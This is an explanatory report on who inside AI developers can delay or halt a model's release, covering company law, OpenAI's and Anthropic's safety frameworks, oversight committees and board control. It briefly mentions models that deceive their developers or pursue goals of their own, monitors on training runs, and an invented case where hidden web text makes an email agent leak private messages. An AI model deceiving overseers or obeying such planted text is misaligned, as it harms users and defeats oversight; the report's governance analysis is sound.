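# Who can delay or halt the release of an AI model: decision power inside AI developers

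## What does it take to stop the release of an AI model?

The AI models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large computer programs that learn their behaviour from examples rather than following handwritten rules. The company that trains a model is its developer, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Release means making the model available to people outside the company, whether to everyone or to a chosen group. Before release, developers test for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. When the tests reveal a problem, someone has to decide whether the release goes ahead. Who decides, and whether a decision to hold the model back would stand, depend on company law, the developer's own rules and how far along the model is when the problem is found.

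### From training to release

Training produces a very long list of numbers, called the model's weights, which set how strongly each part of the program influences the others. Anyone with the weights and enough computer chips can run the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first and largest phase of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then alternate between further training and testing until the model behaves as they intended.

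The earliest way to stop a release is to pause training. Engineers regularly save copies of the weights, so a paused run can resume later, though expensive chips may stand idle. A developer might pause this early because thieves can steal a model's weights before its release, and because some faults, such as a tendency to deceive its developers, may be detectable only during training. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers the safety frameworks of twelve developers, which are their published policies on which risks they test for, what safeguards those risks require and who decides. Eight of the twelve set conditions for halting development, and nine set them for halting deployment.

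The next stage is internal deployment, when the company's own staff use the model, often long before any customer sees it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists writing code, generating training data, testing other models and doing safety research among the uses. A faulty model could do harm here without ever reaching the public, by introducing weaknesses into the company's software or corrupting the data that trains its successor. The company can guard against this by restricting access, which can mean letting fewer employees use the model, denying it access to sensitive systems, or requiring a person to review its work.

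Postponing a model's public launch does not end its use inside the company. That takes a separate decision, and outsiders will rarely know whether anyone has made it, because developers have no standard way of reporting on the models they use in-house. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report on internal use, found that "deploy" could usually cover more than public release, so a promise not to "deploy" an unsafe model may or may not rule out using it internally.

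When *AI Behind Closed Doors* was published in 2025, there seemed to be no rules for internal deployment. California has since passed SB 53, which requires large developers to describe how they review risks before using a model extensively in-house.

Developers test a model more intensively as its launch approaches. If the results are bad, they can postpone the release while they add safeguards and test again, or scrap the model and work on another. Good results do not reliably predict how a model will behave after release, which is one reason to begin with a limited release to selected customers or researchers and watch what happens. Stopping the release at this stage can be as simple as not giving anyone else access.

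General release takes two forms. With a hosted model, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls or rents, and users send requests to it. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the developer can still monitor use, limit it, cut off particular users, update the safeguards or discontinue the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, and the developer can do none of these things to the downloaded copies. Whoever has a copy can remove the safety training, connect the model to other software and pass it on without the developer knowing.

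Product-safety law distinguishes withdrawal, which stops further supply of a product, from recall, which brings back what customers already have. Switching off a hosted model does both, because customers never had the weights. The developer of an open-weight model can take down its own download page but cannot retrieve or disable copies that others have already downloaded. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the remaining control lies mostly with the websites that distribute models and the businesses that run them.

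Even withdrawing a hosted model doesn't undo what people have already done with its answers. Competitors may have used them to train their own models, a technique known as distillation. Withdrawal also doesn't stop anyone who has stolen the weights from running the model.

### Who runs a company

Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so its law is a reasonable guide to how power is divided among shareholders, directors and executives. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, a board of directors manages the company or oversees those who do, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. Shareholders elect the directors, and holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove them with or without a reason, though there are exceptions, such as some boards whose members serve staggered terms. The board normally appoints the chief executive, whom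 it can dismiss and who runs the company from day to day with the other officers.

A decision to delay a model can be overturned by people with more authority. If a head of safety postpones a launch, the chief executive can ordinarily reverse that decision. The board can overrule or replace the chief executive, and shareholders who dislike what the board did can elect different directors.

The law also affects what the board may aim for. According to court rulings quoted in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026), directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must seek to maximise its long-term value for shareholders, and may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end. This duty allows caution, since a disastrous launch could ruin the company. A delay is harder to defend if it protects other people but costs shareholders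 money even in the long run.

In Delaware, a public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter (Delaware Code, *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*). On July 29, 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery issued its first written decision on this duty, in a dispute over the financing of a student lender. The court held that directors need not pursue the highest price for shareholders, even when selling control of the company. According to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, directors have broad protection if their decision is informed, disinterested and not so unreasonable that nobody of sound judgment would approve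 it.

The case did not involve AI safety, but the same reasoning should protect a board whether it gives up revenue to delay a dangerous model or weighs the danger and launches anyway. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is the smaller stake.

Other arrangements change who picks the directors. A company's charter can give one class of shares the right to elect some or all of the board, and a nonprofit can hold those shares. Even investors who put in most of the money then can't replace those directors, because only the class that elected them can remove them without cause. The nonprofit's own board has a mission to serve and no shareholders to pay, and it often chooses its own new members.

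Shares with extra votes tend to concentrate power in a founder. Suppose a founder owns 100 shares with ten votes each and the public owns 900 shares with one vote each. The founder owns a tenth of the stock but has 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, about 53 per cent, which is normally enough to choose the board. A founder who is also the chief executive can then choose the directors who are supposed to supervise them.

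### The right to decide and the power to decide

All of this describes formal authority, the right to decide under a law, charter, contract or company policy. Formal authority can differ a good deal from control over what happens. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) observes that shareholders have limited control over boards, that top executives may dominate boards, and that executives often approve what their divisions propose with little scrutiny. The paper's explanation is that a superior can always overrule a subordinate, but one who knows little about the choice will usually accept the recommendation for fear of picking something worse.

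In their model, a principal (say, a board) learns enough to judge the options with probability E, and an agent (say, the chief executive) does so with probability e. An informed board picks what it prefers. If only the chief executive is informed, the board approves the chief executive's favourite. The board's expected payoff is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where B is the value to the board of its own best option, α is the share of that value it can expect from the chief executive's favourite, and g(E) is the cost of becoming informed. The chief executive has real authority with probability (1 − E)·e. If the board is informed a fifth of the time and the chief executive nine-tenths of the time, that comes to 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, even though the board holds the formal right to decide in every case.

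Several things make a board less likely to stop a release. An overloaded board investigates each matter less, and a board facing an urgent decision is more likely to approve it without investigating. Aghion and Tirole also found that a subordinate whose aims differ sharply from the superior's has reason to withhold information that the superior could use to overrule them. If reversing a project is costly once it has begun, a superior will step in only when the expected loss from continuing exceeds that cost. A board that would have postponed a launch over a moderate risk might not withdraw a product that customers already rely on.

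The theoretical model fits AI releases imperfectly. In it, nothing happens if neither side is informed, whereas a launch with a date and a marketing budget may go ahead unless somebody intervenes. The basic model also leaves out retaliation. A director who blocks a launch may lose their seat, and a chief executive who blocks one may lose investors' support. Real power, the ability to make a decision hold, depends on who can punish the person who made the decision as well as on who understands it.

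### Four conditions for a working stop

For a stop to work, the person making the decision needs information, authority, independence and time (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026, *Who Can Say No?*). An invented case shows how each can fail.

A company plans to launch a model that can browse the web and handle a customer's email. A week before the launch, a tester discovers that hidden text on a web page can make the model forward private messages to a stranger. The attack works about one time in five, and the tester thinks a proper fix will take three weeks.

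The person deciding whether to stop a release needs enough information to judge how serious a problem is. Suppose a tester has the logs and understands a fault, but the chief executive gets only a one-page launch summary that describes it as a known issue with a fix under way. The summary is accurate but little help in judging how serious the fault is.

Suppose the tester gets the full logs to the head of safety, who agrees that the launch should wait. Under company policy, the head of safety can recommend a delay but lacks the authority to order one. The company could let the head of safety postpone any launch for, say, thirty days, but that power might go unused because the head of safety reports to the executive in charge of the product. That executive sets the head of safety's bonus and has promised the launch date to a large customer. The head of safety would also need independence,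 which means being able to block a launch without their pay or job depending on someone who wants it to go ahead.

The board has the authority to intervene, and most of its members have no stake in the launch date. But its next meeting is on Thursday, two days after the launch. If it held an emergency call on Monday, the directors would have one evening to understand a technical dispute between the chief executive and a tester they have never met, and they would probably defer to the chief executive.

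The company has options besides a full delay. It could launch with the email feature switched off, or give the model to a few hundred customers who know about the fault. It could also launch as planned and withdraw the model if attacks begin, accepting that some people will already have lost messages. If it plans to publish the weights, it won't be able to withdraw the model later, so anyone who wants to stop the release has until Monday night.

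## Who decides on a release under the companies' own rules?

The email fault in the invented case would probably never reach the formal release procedure at OpenAI or Anthropic, because both companies wrote their safety frameworks for catastrophes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or badly hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns dangers on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Leaking private messages is far less severe than either. Neither framework names the person who decides whether to ship a model with such a fault, and the decision presumably follows the ordinary chain of command up to the chief executive.

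OpenAI and Anthropic describe their procedures for catastrophic risks in detail. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes most of the decisions, while at Anthropic the chief executive makes most of them together with one other employee.

### OpenAI

OpenAI tracks three abilities that could cause severe harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if, for example, it can carry out attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish. It counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many of the best-defended real systems without human help. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical model needs them during development.

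OpenAI's procedure begins with automated tests. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), whose members are leaders from different parts of the company. The SAG judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for slower and more expensive evidence first, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model. The SAG also decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear.

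If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could come about, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes. OpenAI wants these proposals to be as "non-disruptive" as possible. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive has designated, can accept or reject the SAG's advice. Leadership makes the go/no-go decision and may accept whatever risk is left.

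OpenAI's leadership can also decide on a release without the SAG's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster". If the SAG wanted another month of testing before giving an opinion, the chief executive could launch the model without waiting. Leadership also appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who has the final word within the group. It could therefore decline to reappoint a member who keeps recommending delays.

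Advice can influence a release even when the chief executive is free to reject it. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, a chief executive who hasn't studied the evidence will often go along with people who have. Staff will also probably find out if the chief executive launches a model against the SAG's advice. OpenAI documents the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information.

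The quality of the advice depends on the people who run the tests. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

The advice also depends on the standard that the SAG applies, which OpenAI defined loosely. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the SAG and leadership judge what is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, welcomed the framework's clearer structure and its attention to misbehaving models inside the company. But it complained that OpenAI had not specified how sure it must be that the safeguards work, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The complaint seems fair, because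 two chief executives could read the same Safeguards Report and reach opposite decisions without breaking the rules.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, sits above leadership. Under the Preparedness Framework, the SSC can see how the process works, review decisions and demand reports, but its power to delay a release comes from other documents. The framework lets the board reverse a decision and order a different course. Leadership can launch a model without waiting for the SSC or the board, so a reversal could come after the model is public. That would be too late if the company had published the weights.

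In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European rules. It covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, is the official provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the European Union, and its board oversees the models' risks "for EU purposes".

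OpenAI does not explain what the Irish directors could do if they objected to a launch that the chief executive had approved. They might refuse to offer the model in Europe, since their company is the one responsible there. But a parent company can normally replace a subsidiary's directors, and the document refers to the procedure involving the SAG and leadership for details of release decisions. OpenAI (2026) said when it published the new document that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

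OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before it moves to outside users. This extends formal review to internal deployment, where outsiders see least. The SSC oversees the process, and the SAG "may" review the outcome, so a model could advance without SAG review.

### A veto over training

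Under OpenAI's 2025 rules for Critical models, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so the halt lasts only until the company has written it.

OpenAI's framework did not include such a standard when the rule first mattered. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on August 7, 2026, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet new, stricter controls and let the rest continue. On September 1, its *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and set out stronger safeguards. Whether the partial pause met the duty to halt depends on whether the new controls amounted to the missing standard, which the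 framework leaves OpenAI to judge.

By then OpenAI had decided that its rules needed replacing. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that most of the Preparedness Framework dated from December 2023 and that the framework no longer suited the systems OpenAI was building. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to revise it and described a new rule for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Automated monitors now watch this training whenever a powerful model is using tools. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

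A release goes ahead once leadership accepts the risk, however unsure the SAG is. The burden of proof is reversed for training runs. A run with an unexplained alarm is supposed to stop, and the people on call don't have to convince the chief executive first.

OpenAI went further on September 28 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reported that the reviewers would include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and that each reviewer could veto the run. A run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The executives in charge of the run should answer for its safety in their performance reviews.

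A head of safety with such a veto could stop a training run alone, but under the Preparedness Framework nobody below the chief executive or their delegate can stop a release alone. The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express pointed out in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They were also at an early stage, and OpenAI was still working to turn them into a formal framework. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi wrote that the company was trying to put them into practice and thought that full implementation would be a large improvement, though perhaps not enough.

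### Anthropic

Anthropic organises its decisions around Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. A report covers every model the company has released, plus any in-house model that might pose significantly greater risks than those already reported on. The company's experts draft the report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and trusted outsiders usually comment. It then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee responsible for carrying out the policy. Under version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 8, 2026, these two make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any plans for development or deployment that follow from it.

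The RSO has more formal authority than the SAG. The RSO's duties include approving development and deployment decisions, so the RSO should be able to hold a model back by refusing approval. The RSO also checks major contracts against the policy, oversees the resources for carrying it out, receives reports of violations and settles questions of interpretation.

Anthropic did not include a rule for disagreements between the chief executive and the RSO, or specify who appoints and can dismiss the RSO. If the chief executive holds both powers, the RSO is in much the same position as the head of safety in the invented case, except that the RSO's signature is necessary.

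After approving a report, the chief executive and RSO promptly send it, along with their decisions and the internal criticism, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that elects most of the board. The board and LTBT usually learn of a decision after it has been made, and the policy contains no special procedure for reversing it, though the board keeps its usual powers over the chief executive.

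Anthropic doesn't have to publish a Risk Report with each release. If it publishes a report in January and finishes a much more capable model in March, it can release the model that month with a separate published analysis of its risks, and the next full report may not appear until June. For a model that stays inside the company, Anthropic allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Staff may be using the model throughout that period. The next Risk Report must then explain how the company decided to deploy the model internally and whether that decision still looks reasonable. This is useful for accountability, but it comes too late to prevent the internal deployment.

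The board and LTBT must both explicitly approve the Risk Report in advance in one situation, when marginal risk analysis plays a "major role" in a decision to proceed. If Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high level of risk across the industry, it may use this analysis to argue for going ahead because other companies' models make much of that risk unavoidable. The report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, set out the benefits of continuing and describe what the company has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

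The RSO presumably decides when a role is major, since the RSO interprets the policy. One of the two people who would otherwise decide therefore also judges whether they need anyone else's approval. The board and LTBT would see the report and could object that it relies on competitors more than its authors admit. It is less clear how the rule works for a launch between reports, because the two bodies approve the report itself.

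Outside reviewers provide another check, but their comments don't bind anyone. Since April 2026 the LTBT has been able to demand an external review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. A review is compulsory if the report covers a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that could automate AI research) and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving the report, but the board and LTBT may have finished with it by then.

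| | Who recommends | Who decides | Who is told | Who can reverse the decision | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, release of a covered model | The SAG | The chief executive or a delegate | The SSC has access to the process; employees can request a summary | The board | The chief executive or a delegate, after a recommendation from the SAG |
| Anthropic, ordinary case | Internal experts, who draft the Risk Report | The chief executive and RSO | The board and LTBT, promptly afterwards; at least 200 employees see the full report | No special procedure; the board has its usual powers over the chief executive | The board, after consulting the LTBT, on a proposal from the chief executive and RSO |
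| Anthropic, when marginal risk analysis plays a major role | Internal experts, who draft the Risk Report | The chief executive and RSO, with the approval of the board and LTBT | At least 200 employees see the full report | No special procedure | The board, after consulting the LTBT, on a proposal from the chief executive and RSO |

### Other developers

Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI had all published frameworks by 2025 that set thresholds for dangerous abilities, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. xAI relied more than most on numerical test scores. A fixed passing score can leave less room for argument once the results are in, but someone still has to choose the test and the score.

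Some of these companies were vaguer than OpenAI or Anthropic about who decides. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, a model that had crossed a threshold could go on general release only after the "appropriate" corporate governance body had accepted the case for its safety. Meta's framework from the same month left approval to a leadership team. Microsoft was more specific and gave the final decision to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates.

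### Rules that depend on competitors

The rules at both OpenAI and Anthropic let the company take into account what its rivals are doing. To see why this matters, suppose that five developers each have a model that adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe in the coming year. Most people would find the total risk of 5 per cent unacceptable. But each developer can truthfully reply that if it withdrew its own model, the risk would still be 4 per cent, and it would lose its customers and its influence over how the technology develops. If all five keep their models for this reason, the risk stays at 5 per cent.

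Under its own rules, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for its models in a given area if another developer releases a High or Critical system in that area without comparable protection. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the competitor's, and it must share information to support that claim.

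The requirement to stay more protective than the competitor prevents the worst kind of race, in which two companies keep citing each other's cuts to safeguards to justify their own. But it still ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of the least careful developer. If a rival releases a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, that rival's safeguards would be easy to exceed. OpenAI would then depend on its own judgement that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased, and the Preparedness Framework doesn't require anyone outside the usual procedure to approve that judgement.

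OpenAI also considers competitors in its routine decisions. When the SAG assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, it takes into account the risk that other companies' models already create. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge when it lowers its requirements, but this comparison could change an ordinary SAG recommendation without triggering that duty.

Anthropic's rules can also require it to delay depending on its competitors' progress and safety efforts. If the company has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It will delay development and deployment until it can do so or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument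 for safety, it will delay until its overall efforts to reduce risk match or exceed theirs. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, the company will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay.

These promises don't cover what may be the most likely situation, in which Anthropic and two rivals are all close to a highly capable model, and one rival has strong safeguards while the other has weak ones. Anthropic isn't clearly in the lead, so it has no duty to delay for that reason. The promise to match careful rivals doesn't apply either, because one competitor can't make a strong case for safety. Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in cases that its commitments don't cover, but it would not have to. If it went ahead because of the careless rival, marginal risk analysis would probably play a major role, and the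 board and the LTBT would have to approve the decision.

Uncertainty also makes delay less likely. Companies keep their unreleased models secret, so they will rarely have clear evidence that nobody else is close. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to determine which situation it is in, and its duties to delay don't apply without strong evidence.

### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

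Anthropic's rules used to be less conditional. In its earlier policy, the company committed to reduce the risks from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did, and the 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, ended that promise. Anthropic now separates its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not commit to meeting the industry standard unilaterally. It publishes its goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, grades its own progress on them, and describes them as "not hard commitments". It still recommends that developers make a strong argument for the safety of the most dangerous models, but whether Anthropic must delay until it can make one depends on its competitors.

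Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one developer might not make anyone safer. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. It also argued that its old lists of required controls for future models had been too rigid, and that it could not yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had become dangerous.

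The difficulty with tests was already affecting Anthropic's decisions. On February 10, two weeks before rewriting its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than the company liked. Under the old rules, crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to make a documented case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. The old limits were therefore close to having an effect when Anthropic dropped them, though the timing doesn't prove that it changed the policy to avoid them.

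One objection to the rewrite is that Anthropic gave up its pledge before the problem it feared had appeared. Anthropic itself wrote that this situation, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones press on, "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the pledge and added an exception for that case, with the board and LTBT deciding when the exception applied. Anthropic answers that the situation looked likely enough to prepare for, but that hardly explains why it gave up the pledge in all other cases too.

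Another objection is that any developer can use the same argument. Most AI companies think they are more responsible than their rivals, and a company that thinks this will usually conclude that the world is better off if it keeps competing. The argument may be correct for one of them, but outsiders can't easily tell which. Anthropic accepts part of this point, since it wants third parties to judge developers' safety arguments and says that regulating all frontier developers is probably the best way to implement its recommendations.

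In the company's favour, the old pledge was weaker than it looked, because it was part of a voluntary policy that Anthropic could amend, as it did in February 2026. An unconditional promise gives the public false comfort if the company drops it once it becomes too burdensome. The new version at least states openly when Anthropic would go ahead. It also introduced regular Risk Reports and requires Anthropic to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models pose as much risk.

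In April, version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate. Nothing in the policy had ever prevented this, so the change matters little to a chief executive who wants to stop. The old pledge was more useful to a chief executive under pressure to continue, who could tell investors and colleagues that the rules left no choice. Under the current policy, a chief executive who delays a model will usually have to defend the delay as a choice.

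Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Some changes strengthened oversight, such as the LTBT's new powers over external review, while others narrowed it slightly. For example, the company previously had to give the unredacted Risk Report to all staff with regular clearance, but since July it has had to give it to only 200 employees or more. All staff with regular clearance still get a version with minimal redactions.

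Someone who can change a safety framework can also avoid being bound by it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the standard decision-making process. The chief executive or a delegate therefore makes the final decision, even though the framework is meant to constrain that same person's release decisions. For the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's lawyers manage updates, and the company presents important ones to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and the Irish board "for oversight". OpenAI has 30 days after an update to publish its reasons, so a change could take effect before the public hears of it.

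Anthropic's chief executive can't change the company's Responsible Scaling Policy alone. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. The board doesn't need the trust's consent, so it could remove the requirement that the trust approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on what competitors are doing, even if the trust objected.

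## Who can overrule or replace the chief executive?

A board can overrule or dismiss a chief executive, so the people who choose its directors have power over every release. At OpenAI, a nonprofit appoints the whole board, so investors have almost no say in the choice. Anthropic divides the choice between an independent trust and the company's founders. At Meta and SpaceX, the chief executive controls most of the shareholder votes.

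### OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that builds and sells the models. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to make the nonprofit a large shareholder without control. The plan needed approval from the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has significant operations. After talks with both, OpenAI dropped the proposal to end the nonprofit's control. Under the structure it adopted instead on October 28, 2025, the Foundation owns 26 per cent of the company and Microsoft owns 27 per cent, but the Foundation alone appoints the directors (Fried and Reiter, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, 2026).

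The other shareholders can remove up to a third of the directors in any twelve months if holders of two-thirds of their votes agree. Fried and Reiter think this power is weak because the Foundation can immediately fill the empty seats with people it prefers.

The Foundation's directors choose their own successors. In the spring of 2026 there were eight, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. Seven of the eight made up the company's entire board, so dismissing Altman would have taken four votes. An earlier board briefly dismissed him in 2023. A majority of the Foundation's directors could also replace the company's board and let the new directors dismiss him, but this would rarely change the result because almost the same people sat on both boards.

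Stopping a release can take fewer people than replacing the chief executive. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI announced that its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), along with the full board, would have the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. OpenAI granted this power voluntarily, but the attorneys general later made it a condition of not objecting to the company's restructuring. Under their agreements with OpenAI, the Foundation must keep the committee, which can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if the model has passed every threshold in the company's safety framework.

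The committee can therefore act on faults that the Preparedness Framework does not cover. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Associated Press that the committee's concerns went well beyond existential dangers. One of his examples was an AI agent that encounters malicious text on the internet and leaks data, which is similar to the email fault in the invented case (O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*).

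The committee has four members. Altman left it in 2024, and the attorneys general require that its chair not sit on the company's board. The chair, Kolter, attends that board's meetings as an observer and can see its information on safety decisions. The other three members are company directors. If the committee decides by simple majority, stopping a release takes three votes, at least two of them from company directors. Those directors will know a lot about the launch, but they may have already supported it as board members.

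OpenAI's charter makes it easier for directors to object. On safety and security issues, they must consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people at most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests, and they cannot be held liable for following this rule. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation only have to balance its mission with those interests. But an OpenAI director could also cite the mission when voting for a launch, by arguing that people would benefit from having the model sooner.

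It is hard to tell how often the committee wins changes in private, or whether it has ever objected to anything. In the interview, published in November 2025, Kolter declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. He described its members as able to "request delays", which sounds weaker than the authority in the agreements.

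The committee's power also depends on what its members know. OpenAI's leadership briefs them on safety tests before major releases, and they hear regularly from the safety and security teams. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy nonprofit Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire its own staff. Without staff, the four members, who all have other jobs, have to rely on what OpenAI's employees choose to show them.

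The attorneys general could in principle step in if the committee neglected its work, or if the Foundation appointed or kept company directors who worked against the mission. Fried and Reiter doubt that the two offices have the will, the means or the political clout to do this well, and they see little that anyone else could do. The Foundation's directors also have their own reason to favour growth, because the Foundation profits from its stake in the company and they decide which causes receive the money.

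### Anthropic

In 2023, Anthropic created a new kind of shareholder, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), explaining that it wanted directors who did not answer only to investors. The trust holds a single Class T share, which pays nothing but carries the right to elect and remove some of the directors. That right grew in stages until it covered a majority of the board. The trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors in consultation with the company.

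Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, before selling shares to the public. The filing kept the trust's right to choose a majority of the board. But the trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* pointed out. Unlike the SSC, it has no general veto over releases, though it must approve Risk Reports that rely heavily on what competitors are doing.

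In any other case, trustees who objected to a launch would have to persuade their elected directors to intervene. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them and ask the new ones to overrule Amodei. That could work if the disagreement lasted months, but it would be of little use a week before a launch.

The trust also needs to fill its seats to have a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board as of October 7, before the share sale. The trust was entitled to four of the seven seats but had filled only three, with Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The other three directors were Amodei; his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president; and Yasmin Razavi, an investor. The empty seat left the trust's directors without a majority,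 and the charter then in force let Amodei, as chief executive, break a tie. It is unclear whether he could have used that vote to save his own job, and loops expected another change to the charter before the shares went on sale. With all seven seats filled, the trust's four directors could dismiss him without anyone else's support.

The founders' power comes from another single share, in Class F. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), it carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost every shareholder decision, including the election of every director the trust doesn't choose. It pays no dividends, and issuing more stock cannot dilute it. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds the share, and a majority of the seven decides how to vote it, so Amodei needs three of the others to agree with him. If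 the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes, so the public shareholders decide.

Each founder also has about 1.6 per cent of the total vote through ordinary shares after the sale, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If all seven vote the same way, they have about 61 per cent. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, but they would keep the special share after doing so. That share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days.

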